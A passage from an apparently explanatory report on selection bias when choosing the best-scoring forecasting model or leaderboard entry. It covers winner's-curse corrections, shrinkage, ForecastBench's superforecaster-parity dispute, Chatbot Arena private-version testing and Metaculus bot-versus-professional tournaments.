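1. Test whether all the remaining models are equally good.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the model with the worst result and return to step 1.
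3. If it does not, stop and report the models that remain.

The procedure's false positives do not accumulate, as they normally would over many tests in a row. With enough data, it removes the inferior models first. A best model can be removed only once all the remaining models are equally good, and a 5% test then rejects equality at most 5% of the time. If the test does not reject equality, the procedure stops.

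A large set means the data cannot separate the models, and Hansen and colleagues consider this a strength. They found that relatively few forecasts remained in the set for a period of volatile inflation, while a later, calmer period contained less information about which was best. The forecast that repeated last month's inflation was excluded in both periods. However, Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) reported in a correction that a programming error had paired the wrong test statistic with the elimination rule in this analysis. The general method is sound if the software uses a matching statistic and rule.

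The method assumes that the expected difference between any two models stays the same throughout the test. This is doubtful when a grid combines several test periods, since one model may lead only on older events that it saw in training. The guarantee also applies only to the models in the comparison, so an untested model could be better than all of them.

Multiple comparisons with the best adds the size of the gaps. Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, calculated intervals for the difference between each option and the best of the others. Let Dᵢ be model i's score minus the highest score among the other models, and let c be a margin that makes all the intervals correct together 95% of the time. When the scores are equally noisy, the interval for model i runs

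from min(0, Dᵢ − c) to max(0, Dᵢ + c)

Suppose five models each answer the same 300 questions, with accuracies near 60% and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The margin c is then about six points:

| Model | Score | Dᵢ | Interval | Could be the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 68% | +3 | −3 to +9 | Yes |
| Q | 65% | −3 | −9 to +3 | Yes |
| R | 63% | −5 | −11 to +1 | Yes |
| S | 61% | −7 | −13 to 0 | No |
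| T | 55% | −13 | −19 to 0 | No |

Someone who picks P loses at most three points compared with the best of the others, which may be reason enough to stop testing. P's lead would have to exceed c to show that P is the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* adapts this method to language models by resampling questions for all models together. Its 95% sets on simulated leaderboards contain between eight and 35 models.

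Both methods need comparable scores, so a tester should not mix raw accuracies from different horizons. The tester can instead compare the models' weighted average accuracies across horizons, with the weights fixed in advance, or compare the models separately at each horizon and correct for the number of horizons.

### Shrinking high scores towards the average

Shrinkage is a simple way to get a better estimate of the winner's accuracy, which none of these tests provides. It moves every score towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are.

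Suppose the underlying accuracies in the 200-cell grid now differ, following a normal distribution with an average m of 60% and a standard deviation τ of 2 points. The sampling error still has a standard deviation σ of 4.9 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4.9²), or 5.3 points, and the best of them averages about 60 + 2.75 × 5.3, or 74.5%. Given a score X, the expected underlying accuracy is

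m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (X − m)

The fraction is 4/28, or one-seventh, which is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences. The winner's lead of 14.5 points therefore shrinks to about two, and the corrected estimate is about 62%. A 95% interval under the same assumptions runs from about 58% to 66%. The truly best of the 200 cells has an underlying accuracy of about 65.5%, so the top scorer is usually a different, weaker cell.

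The formula does not include the number of cells, so once m and τ are known, the estimate for a score of 74.5% is 62% whether that score is the highest of 200 or the only one. Under this prior, the scores already determine which cell won, so learning that it won adds no information.

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if every cell has the same number of questions, but it can reverse the order of two cells if the numbers differ. Using the same m and τ, a score of 75% on 25 questions shrinks to 60.6%, while 68% on 400 questions shrinks to 63.2%. This removes much of the advantage that noisy, long-horizon cells have in reaching the top of a table. If some horizons are easier than others, each score should move towards the average for its own horizon.

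The tester has to estimate the spread of true accuracies, usually by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the observed scores. This estimate is rough even with 200 independent cells. Lowering or raising it by one standard error gives a corrected score of about 60.7% or 63.2%. Correlated errors also make the cells' scores more alike. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the scores in this example would have a variance of about 16, and subtracting the full sampling variance of 24 would give a negative estimate. The tester should instead subtract only the variance of the errors that the cells do not share, which is 12.

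The correction also depends on the assumed distribution of true accuracies. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a study of online product experiments, finds that a Bayesian estimate of this kind removes the selection bias when the assumed distribution is correct. If one model's true accuracy were 75% and all the others' were near 60%, the formula would shrink a score of 75% to about 62%, 13 points too low.

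Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, tested shrinkage in simulations based on American neighbourhoods ranked by economic mobility. Shrinkage reduced the bias in the estimates for the top-ranked neighbourhoods but did not eliminate it. Depending on the region, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time. Coverage was lowest, on average, where the true values were furthest from a normal distribution.

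### Estimating the winner's accuracy without a prior

Andrews and colleagues developed corrections that make no assumption about how the true values are spread. The first one starts from the fact that a winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are independent and normal, the winner's possible scores follow a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the accuracy μ for which the observed score X would be in the middle of that truncated curve:

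1 − Φ((X − μ)/σ) = ½ × [1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)]

Here R is the runner-up's score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, whichever model wins. Replacing the ½ with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval. For a winner with a score of 73.5% and a standard error of 4.9 points, the results depend heavily on the lead:

| Lead over the runner-up | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
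|---|---|---|
| 9.8 points | 73% | 62% to 83% |
| 4.9 points | 72% | 54% to 83% |
| 1 point | 58% | below 0% to 81% |

The correction is tiny when the winner has a clear lead, but with a one-point lead the estimate falls below the average of the whole grid and the interval is useless. A narrow win is compatible with almost any lower accuracy, because a weak model that happened to win would usually win narrowly. In large grids, the top two scores are nearly always close. In the grid of 200 equal cells, they are only about 1.7 points apart on average.

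A second approach, projection, uses an interval wide enough to contain the errors of all the cells at once. For 200 independent cells, the interval extends 3.7 standard errors on either side of the winning score, from about 56% to 91%. It is always finite, but it is centred on the inflated score and stays just as wide when there is a clear winner.

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid of the two for most purposes. It first calculates a projection interval at the 99.5% level, then applies the truncated-curve correction on the assumption that the true value is inside that interval. In the example, this keeps the result between about 53% and 94% however close the runner-up is. The table gives their averages for the top-ranked neighbourhoods in 50 regions, measured as the gain in a child's adult income rank:

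| Method | Average estimate | Average width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 percentiles | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 percentiles | 3.58 |
| Truncated curve only | 8.19 percentiles | 21.46 |

The hybrid interval is much narrower because its guarantee is weaker. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time on average across all possible winners, while the truncated-curve interval does so for each possible winner separately. An organisation that deploys whichever model tops its table each quarter may need only the average guarantee, but someone asking about one particular model because it came top has reason to want the stronger one.

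Statisticians disagree about which guarantee should be the default. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) argues for the stronger one, because methods that are right only on average tend to be overconfident when the chosen option was not the best. It also concedes that the stronger guarantee sometimes leaves almost no statistical power.

In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) get narrower intervals by adding a little randomness to the choice. Their method picks an option with a probability that rises steeply with its score, so options that score close to the top also have some chance of being picked. In one simulation, intervals from the older truncated-curve method were about six times as long. The user has to report the option drawn at random, even if another scored slightly higher.

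A correction can also show that selection is not to blame for a disappointing result. Andrews and colleagues re-examined JOBSTART, an American job-training trial at 13 sites. One site, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when the government tried the programme at 12 other sites, earnings fell by $1,135. San Jose had been so far ahead of the other sites in the trial that the truncated-curve and hybrid corrections for the winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3. The programme probably worked less well elsewhere for reasons other than selection, such as weaker links with local employers. If a forecasting model wins by a wide margin and then does badly on new questions, luck in the selection is unlikely to be the reason.

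Scores below the top row of a published table may need correcting too. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the scores of low-ranked options tend to be too low, and extends the same methods to every rank.

### Unrecorded searches and leaked answers

All these methods require a full record of what the tester tried. Suppose someone searches all 200 cells but reports only 20, including the best, and applies Bonferroni to those 20. The accuracy needed for significance drops from 77% to about 74%. If all 200 cells have the same true accuracy, the chance that at least one reaches this lower threshold is about 39%, not the reported 5%. Leaving out low-scoring cells also distorts shrinkage, because it raises the average that the winner's score is pulled towards. The count should include every prompt, search tool and rule for excluding questions that the tester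 could have kept because of its results. If several groups have used the same questions, their attempts count too.

None of these corrections removes the effect of leakage, because they separate a cell's underlying accuracy from luck in which questions were drawn, and leaked answers raise the underlying accuracy itself. A model that is right 70% of the time because it has memorized some of the outcomes passes the Bonferroni threshold as often as a model with the same accuracy and no leakage.

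## Evidence from forecasting leaderboards and reanalyses

Correcting for selection requires a record of everything people tried, and public leaderboards come closer to providing one than most sources do. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, the best-known leaderboard for language model forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

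### How ForecastBench ranks forecasters

Every two weeks, ForecastBench publishes 500 questions about events that are still undecided. Half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. A forecaster gives one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, one per horizon.

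The main ranking pools the horizons, so it does not reward a model for its best one. It also gives market and dataset questions equal weight. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that reanalyses the leaderboard, reports that 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset forecasts had resolved by August 2026. Each resolved market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a resolved dataset forecast.

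The first results, from 2024, showed that a top score can depend on the prompt as well as the model. Karger and colleagues tested 17 models with several kinds of prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with a Brier score of 0.123, using a prompt that set out reasoning steps and included market prices. With the same prices but no reasoning steps, it scored 0.143. GPT-4 Turbo came second with 0.126, but its difference from first place was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.096), even with 6,389 forecasts.

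Newer models answer different questions from older ones, so ForecastBench now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. A forecaster who submits that price scores zero, and one who beats the market scores below zero. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty and skill together, using the questions that different forecasters have in common. Dominus cites simulations by FRI in which rankings by this adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

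The adjustment makes indirect comparisons possible, but these comparisons are less certain when forecasters share few questions. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shares no questions with the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that comparing GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters depends entirely on models that share questions with both.

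FRI waits 50 days before adding a new model to its main ranking, because it found that it needs about that long to estimate the model's performance reliably. According to Dominus's summary of the stability analysis behind this rule, the correlation for market rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9 after 50 days, but only about 70% of the models in the top quarter stay there.

The wait also affects which horizons count. Fifty days after a model's first forecasts, only its seven-day and 30-day dataset forecasts can have resolved. A separate preliminary leaderboard ranks models on dataset questions alone, typically about ten days after submission, so at first it effectively ranks them on seven-day forecasts.

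In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three had fallen below the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls the early result noise in a small sample, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. The rankings alone cannot distinguish selection bias from a real weakness at longer horizons, which would also produce this pattern because the later results included 30-day forecasts.

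### The parity dispute

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values under the hypothesis of equal accuracy were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

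These p-values do not prove parity, because a noisy comparison can fail to detect a real difference. FRI cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the statistical extrapolation from them grows less reliable over time, and that the results could change as more questions resolve. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which it considered more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

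The market result is especially uncertain. In Dominus's figures for 11 August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. The intervals around these scores imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference, so Cassi's lead of 0.0047 is about 0.4 standard errors. These figures are compatible with a sizeable advantage for either side.

The two sides' scores also come from different horizons. Cassi's entry is dated 10 May, so only its seven-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have resolved by FRI's July announcement. The superforecasters' forecasts had been resolving for two years, long enough to include the 365-day horizon. The difficulty adjustment corrects for long-range questions being harder for everyone, but not for a system having an advantage mainly at short range. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Cassi's system matches superforecasters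 a year ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that FRI had compared continually improving AI systems with a human baseline from a single exercise in July 2024. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Its other main objection was that nobody had checked whether the top-ranked systems were forecasting independently or mostly repackaging market prices. Bastani and colleagues had already reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

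A new human baseline would answer the first objection. FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December. Metaculus uses a new human baseline each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters led a team of bots in that season's contest, but the margin was far from significant (p = 0.935).

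A single new round might also be too small to show whether the superforecasters or the AI system is more accurate. The interval for the superforecasters implies that their adjusted market scores have a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If the AI system's scores vary as much and correlate at 0.5 with theirs on shared questions, detecting a true gap of 0.005 with 80% probability would take about 1,300 shared market questions, compared with the 90 that the superforecasters received in 2024.

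### Testing 527 entries against the market price

Dominus compared AI systems and superforecasters with the market instead of with each other. The analysis covered the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions on 11 August 2026. For each entry, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in its average adjusted score, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 527 tests. After correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

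Without correction, two entries had 95% intervals entirely on the better side of zero:

| Entry | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, 10 May 2026 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Luck could easily produce two such results in a search this large. Of the 527 entries, 437 were significantly worse than the market before any correction. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two of them would appear significantly better by chance.

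Dominus's count of zero depends on testing and correcting for better and worse results separately. If a single two-sided correction had covered both, the hundreds of clear losers would have loosened the limit to a p-value of about 0.04, and both entries would probably have passed. But that correction would also have allowed about 20 false positives anywhere in the list, so it would give little assurance about two particular winners. Separate tests suit the question of whether anyone beats the market.

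If someone chose the two entries before running the tests, the p-values need correcting for only two comparisons instead of 527, which gives 0.008 for Cassi and 0.034 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that it is fair to read the uncorrected results because FRI had named Cassi in July and Good Judgment had named the superforecasters in its reply.

This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. FRI chose superforecasters as a comparison group in 2024, before any of the questions resolved. It singled out Cassi in July 2026 because Cassi ranked high, and the August test reused the results behind that rank, so naming Cassi three weeks before the test did not remove the selection bias. A cleaner test would use only market questions that resolved after the July announcement.

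Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price in their prompts, but that price was from ten days before the forecasts were due, and the adjusted score uses the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A forecaster who copied the older price would therefore appear about 0.008 worse than the market. Some of the 442 entries may have matched or beaten the price in their prompts.

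In a separate comparison in the same post, copying the market price from the prompt would earn about 70.9 on ForecastBench's published index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. About three-quarters of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own test models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so much of a high score on market questions can come from the price in the prompt.

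The post lists many limitations. A forecast that resembles a market price does not prove copying, and outside teams do not publish their prompts. The superforecasters and the AI systems answered entirely different market questions, which could bias the comparison because the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%. Dominus estimated that the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The post also acknowledges that FRI had already disclosed every effect it describes, and aims its criticism at how other people use the numbers.

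The reanalysis cannot show how much someone would gain by picking a model's best horizon, because each market question has only one forecast. The dataset questions would suit that purpose better, since each one is repeated at several horizons.

### Why the superforecasters' published score fell

The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The cause was a change in the set of questions behind the index. ForecastBench calculates the market index as

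(1 − √(A + C)) × 100

where A is the forecaster's adjusted score and C is the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions. As new questions resolved, C rose by 37%:

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, C | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score, A | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Index for the market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Index for superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |

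The change does not alter the ranking on any one day, because every forecaster's index uses the same C, but it makes comparisons between dates misleading. The best AI system scored 75.8 in April and Cassi scored 76.6 in August, an apparent gain of less than one point. On August's scale, the April score would be about 71.8, so the real gain was nearly five points. Someone who picked the highest index value from several months could be picking the month with the easiest questions.

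The choice of scale can change a headline result without changing the forecasts or the ranking. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) introduced this index in March 2026, it was still projecting when AI systems would catch up with superforecasters. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that the projected date moved from March to May 2027 when FRI fitted a straight line to the new index instead of the Brier score.

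### How often the top model is really the best

Studies of other leaderboards give a better idea of how often a model ranks first by luck. Most cover coding, reasoning or conversation, which have no forecast horizon, so they show the effect of choosing among models but not among horizons.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated leaderboards using data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The simulation has a known best model, so it shows how often that model wins when the test questions change. Depending on the task, the reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. The sets of 8 to 35 plausible winners described earlier reflect the same uncertainty. Even when the percentage is low, users may lose little by picking the winner, because the leading models may be almost equally good.

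Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top score itself is inflated. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models again and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its original one. They then scaled the result to the size of the full test. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and it was above one point on seven of them. The table shows four examples:

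| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench v2, user requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified is inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so if all 173 models were equally good and had independent errors, the best score should be nearly five points too high. We would expect less inflation than that because many of the models are clearly weaker and all of them attempt the same tasks.

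Even 0.9 points matters when models are close. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A record broken by so little is weak evidence that the new model is better than the previous record holder.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing a winner on a random half of each benchmark and scoring it on the other half. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average, while the corrected score was off by an average of 0.73 points. Half-size tests are noisier, so the 2.38-point drop overstates the inflation on the full benchmarks. But a forecasting test divided by horizon often has 50 or fewer questions per horizon, and inflation exceeded three points on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

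Xu and colleagues note that this correction, like those described earlier, does not remove bias from leaked answers or selective reporting. Their main method also treats tasks as independent, which is less realistic for forecasting questions.

### Gaps between neighbouring ranks

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the model ranked just below it. Only three were statistically significant, even before correcting for selection. The typical gap between the two models was 0.17 standard errors.

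This finding means that a difference of one rank is almost no evidence of which model is better. It does not make the whole ranking meaningless, because neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close. The model in first place may well be better than the one in 50th.

Yang and Chen also found that an average can be noisier than one would expect from its total number of questions. They studied a family of similar models using the average score on two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. Because both had equal weight, the smaller benchmark contributed about 91% of the sampling variance in the average.

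Averages across forecast horizons have the same problem. In the earlier example with 400 questions at a short horizon and 25 at a long one, the long horizon contributes about 94% of the sampling variance of an equal-weight average if the errors are independent. Averaging prevents a tester from picking the best horizon after seeing the results, but a few long-range questions can still determine the ranking.

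### Choosing the datasets that suit a method

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) studied the choice of test datasets, which is much closer to picking a horizon. They tested 13 forecasting methods, from simple statistical rules to neural networks, on the same datasets, including retail sales, tourism and road traffic. They then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best.

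| Number of datasets chosen | Methods that can rank first | Methods that can rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | about 31% | 77% |

Roque and colleagues say that published studies typically use four datasets, and with that many, six of the 13 methods could look like the best. The 31% figure for six datasets follows from their finding that using six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of wrongly naming a winner by about 40%. TCN, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets but could still come first if the right six were selected.

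The study measures how much a researcher could achieve by deliberately choosing datasets, but not how often researchers do this. It also provides little evidence about the role of luck. Some of the datasets contain tens of thousands of series, so many of the differences between methods are probably real. A method that performs best on four carefully chosen datasets may be very good at that kind of data, but it would be a mistake to present it as the best method in general.

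The same mistake is possible with horizons, but Roque and colleagues cannot show how common it is because they used only one forecast horizon for each dataset. Choosing different datasets often changed the horizon, but it also changed the subject and frequency of the data. They also tested conventional forecasting models, so their results may not carry over to language models.

### Publishing only the best variant

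A leaderboard can hide how many models developers tested if they do not have to publish every result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

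The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much luck alone could affect a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a developer who published only the higher score would gain several places without improving the model. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

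With a similar margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average if the errors were independent. Singh and colleagues also simulated versions of differing quality, but they give inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both are well above 20 points, so part of the simulated gain probably comes from finding a better version.

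Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their experiments with real models involved only two pairs, too few to estimate the typical gain from private testing. They also could not see the scores of Meta's unpublished versions, so they could not calculate how much selection had raised Meta's published score.

Yang and Chen instead asked how many hidden versions of a model its developer could have tried before the model's published lead stopped being significant. Under the correlations they considered, 27 versions required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The third-ranked model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard had a significant lead over the next model only if its developer had tried at most two versions.

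A similar calculation could work for a forecaster whose developer publishes only its best-horizon score. Readers would need to assume how many horizons the developer tried and how strongly the scores were correlated. These assumptions would have to differ from those used for versions of one model, which answer the same questions, because forecasts at different horizons may cover different events.

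## Choosing on one set of questions and reporting on another

A tester who still has unused questions can avoid selection bias without a statistical correction. The tester picks a cell using one set of questions, then scores it on held-out questions, which played no part in the choice. If w is the chosen cell, its score on the held-out questions is

Y_w = μ_w + η_w

where μ_w is the cell's underlying accuracy and η_w is its luck in the second draw of questions. A cell may win because it was lucky on the first set, but that has no effect on its luck on the second, so η_w averages zero whichever cell wins. This is true however many cells the tester searched and however strongly their errors are correlated. It is true even if nobody kept a record of the search.

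### The cost of setting questions aside

Suppose each of the 200 cells in the grid has a true accuracy of 60%, and the tester uses 50 of each cell's questions for choosing and the other 50 for reporting. On average, the winner scores about 79% on the first 50 and 60% on the second. With 50 questions, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 370 held-out questions.

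The choice also suffers, because it depends on fewer questions. In the earlier example, one model has an underlying accuracy of 65% and nine others have 60%, with 100 questions each and independent errors:

| | Choose and report on the same 100 | Choose on 50, report on the other 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better model | 35% | about 25% |
| Average true accuracy of the pick | 61.7% | 61.3% |
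| Average reported accuracy | 68.6% | 61.3% |

Splitting the questions costs about half a point of true accuracy and removes an overstatement of nearly seven points.

A held-out score is right on average, but a single one can be far from the true accuracy. After a small search, it may be a worse estimate than the inflated score it replaces. The following figures assume equally good, independent cells with 100 questions each. Using half the questions to choose a cell and the other half to report its accuracy gives a smaller typical error (the root mean square) only when the search covers six or more cells. With 200 cells, the split reduces the typical error from nearly 14 points to seven.

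The bias returns if the tester scores several finalists on the held-out questions and reports the best. With two equally good finalists and 50 questions, the reported score is about four points too high if their errors are independent. It also returns if the tester discards a disappointing held-out score and tries another cell. Holding out questions doesn't remove leakage, since a model may remember the answers to both sets.

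### Splitting by event and by date

The argument for held-out questions holds only if luck on one set is independent of luck on the other. A random split can violate this independence, because one event often settles several questions, and those questions can end up in both sets.

Suppose each cell's 100 questions form 50 pairs. Both questions in a pair depend on the same event, and a model always gets both right or both wrong. If the tester randomly splits the questions in half, about half of the pairs are divided between the two halves. The winner of the 200-cell search then averages about 68% on the held-out half, although its true accuracy is 60%. Keeping each pair together brings the average back to 60%, but the held-out half then covers only 25 separate events, so the 95% interval is about 19 points either way.

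All the forecasts of one event, whatever their horizon, also have to go on the same side of the split. If a model is chosen partly because of its seven-day forecast of an interest-rate decision, its 30-day forecast of the same decision is not really held out.

The split should usually follow the calendar as well, with earlier events for choosing and later ones for reporting, because people will use the chosen model on future events. To keep the two sets apart, all the questions used for choosing should settle before the models make their first forecasts for the reporting set, so long horizons force the tester to discard many forecasts. Suppose a tester has one year of 90-day forecasts and splits it at the end of June. The forecasts that settle within the year were made from January to early October. The tester has to drop those made from April to June, about a third of the total, because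 they were made before the split and settle after it.

A random split can also give an unbiased estimate of accuracy on questions that differ from those the forecaster will face. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting-recognition contest in which census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test. Some systems had error rates below 1% on held-out samples from the census workers but did much worse on the students' writing. A forecaster that does well on held-out questions from 2025 may likewise do worse on questions from 2027.

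Old questions can also be a poor basis for choosing a model. Thomas and colleagues compared language models trained on all the text up to a certain date with models trained on only the last five years of it. The most recent yearly evaluation identified the better model in 97% of cases. On general web text, a five-year-old evaluation did so in only 51% of cases, about the same as chance. On medical and scientific text, the age of the evaluation made little difference.

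### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

FutureEval, a series of forecasting tournaments run by Metaculus, uses one set of questions to pick the best bots and another to compare them with Metaculus's professional forecasters. The bots are programs that use language models to research and answer questions. Using the same questions for both steps would exaggerate the bots' ability.

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Metaculus had drawn about a third of the questions at random for ten professionals to answer as well, which left 198 questions for the bots alone and 99 for both groups. The comparison had three steps:

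1. Rank the bots by their total score on the 198 bot-only questions.
2. Form a team from the top ten. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.
3. Compare this team with the team of professionals on the 99 shared questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the comparison score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. The bot team averaged −1.25, so the professionals were slightly ahead. If the bots forecast 79%, the professionals forecast 80%, and the event happens, the score is about −1.25. The 95% interval, −4.87 to 2.37, is compatible with a small advantage for either side.

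This interval implies that the score has a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. With that much noise, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% probability would take about 1,650 shared questions, or 17 seasons of 99 questions each.

If Metaculus had ranked the bots on all 297 questions, cassi and jonahSingerbot would have replaced laertes and nostreambot in the team. On the shared questions, cassi and jonahSingerbot came fourth and sixth among the bots, while laertes and nostreambot finished outside the top ten. Part of the team's strength would then have come from choosing bots by their results on the same questions used to score the team. Six of the ten bots that Metaculus did choose were also in the top ten on the shared questions.

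Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score so that a bot can't win by getting lucky on a few questions. Two bots had averages high enough for the top five, but one had answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, and the other had answered only 137 and finished 21st.

Wilson also tried other team sizes on the shared questions. The top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and a team of four did best. Reporting the four-bot result as the main one would have reintroduced selection bias, even though the members were chosen on the bot-only questions. The bias would probably have been small, since teams of similar size share most of their members and make similar forecasts. Metaculus has used its current selection rule since early 2025, so it did not pick a team of ten to suit the spring results.

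The gap was even smaller in the summer results, published on 1 December 2026, in which Wilson reports an average of −0.26 for the top ten bots. With the season's p-value of 0.935, this implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from about −7 to +6, so the summer estimate is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise. The change between seasons was not significant (p = 0.784). A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so picking good bots clearly made a difference.

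The split is by question, not by time. The bot-only and shared questions cover the same months, so luck with a single political surprise could improve the same bots' scores on both. Metaculus reduces the weight of some related bot-only questions, but this doesn't make the two sets independent. The design therefore shows how the best bots did in one season better than it shows how they will do in the next. Bot makers can also change their bots during a season, so a bot chosen for the team may differ slightly from the version later compared with the professionals.

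### Nested validation

A single split uses each question only once, either for choosing or for reporting. Nested validation gets more from the same data by repeating the whole process of choosing. A version for forecasts works as follows:

1. Divide the events into blocks in order of time, such as four quarters.
2. Use the first quarter to choose a cell, following the complete procedure, including any search over prompts or tools.
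3. Score that cell on the second quarter.
4. Choose again using the first two quarters, and score the new choice on the third. Continue to the last quarter.
5. Average the scores from the quarters that were not yet part of the choice.

The table gives invented results for a test with 100 questions per quarter:

| Quarters used for choosing | Cell chosen | Score when chosen | Score on the next quarter |
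|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model C, 90 days | 70% | 59% |
| 1–2 | Model A, 30 days | 66% | 61% |
| 1–3 | Model A, 30 days | 64% | 63% |
| **Average** | | **67%** | **61%** |

The 61% comes from 300 questions, so its standard error is about 2.8 points if the questions are independent. The six-point gap between the averages estimates how much choosing inflates a score in this test, although changes in question difficulty could also contribute.

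The result describes the selection procedure rather than a particular model. In this example, the tester chose two different cells and would probably choose again, using the data from all four quarters, before using a model. That last choice would have no held-out score. A company that re-selects its forecaster every quarter may want this figure, but a reader who wants to know the accuracy of model A needs to test it on new questions.

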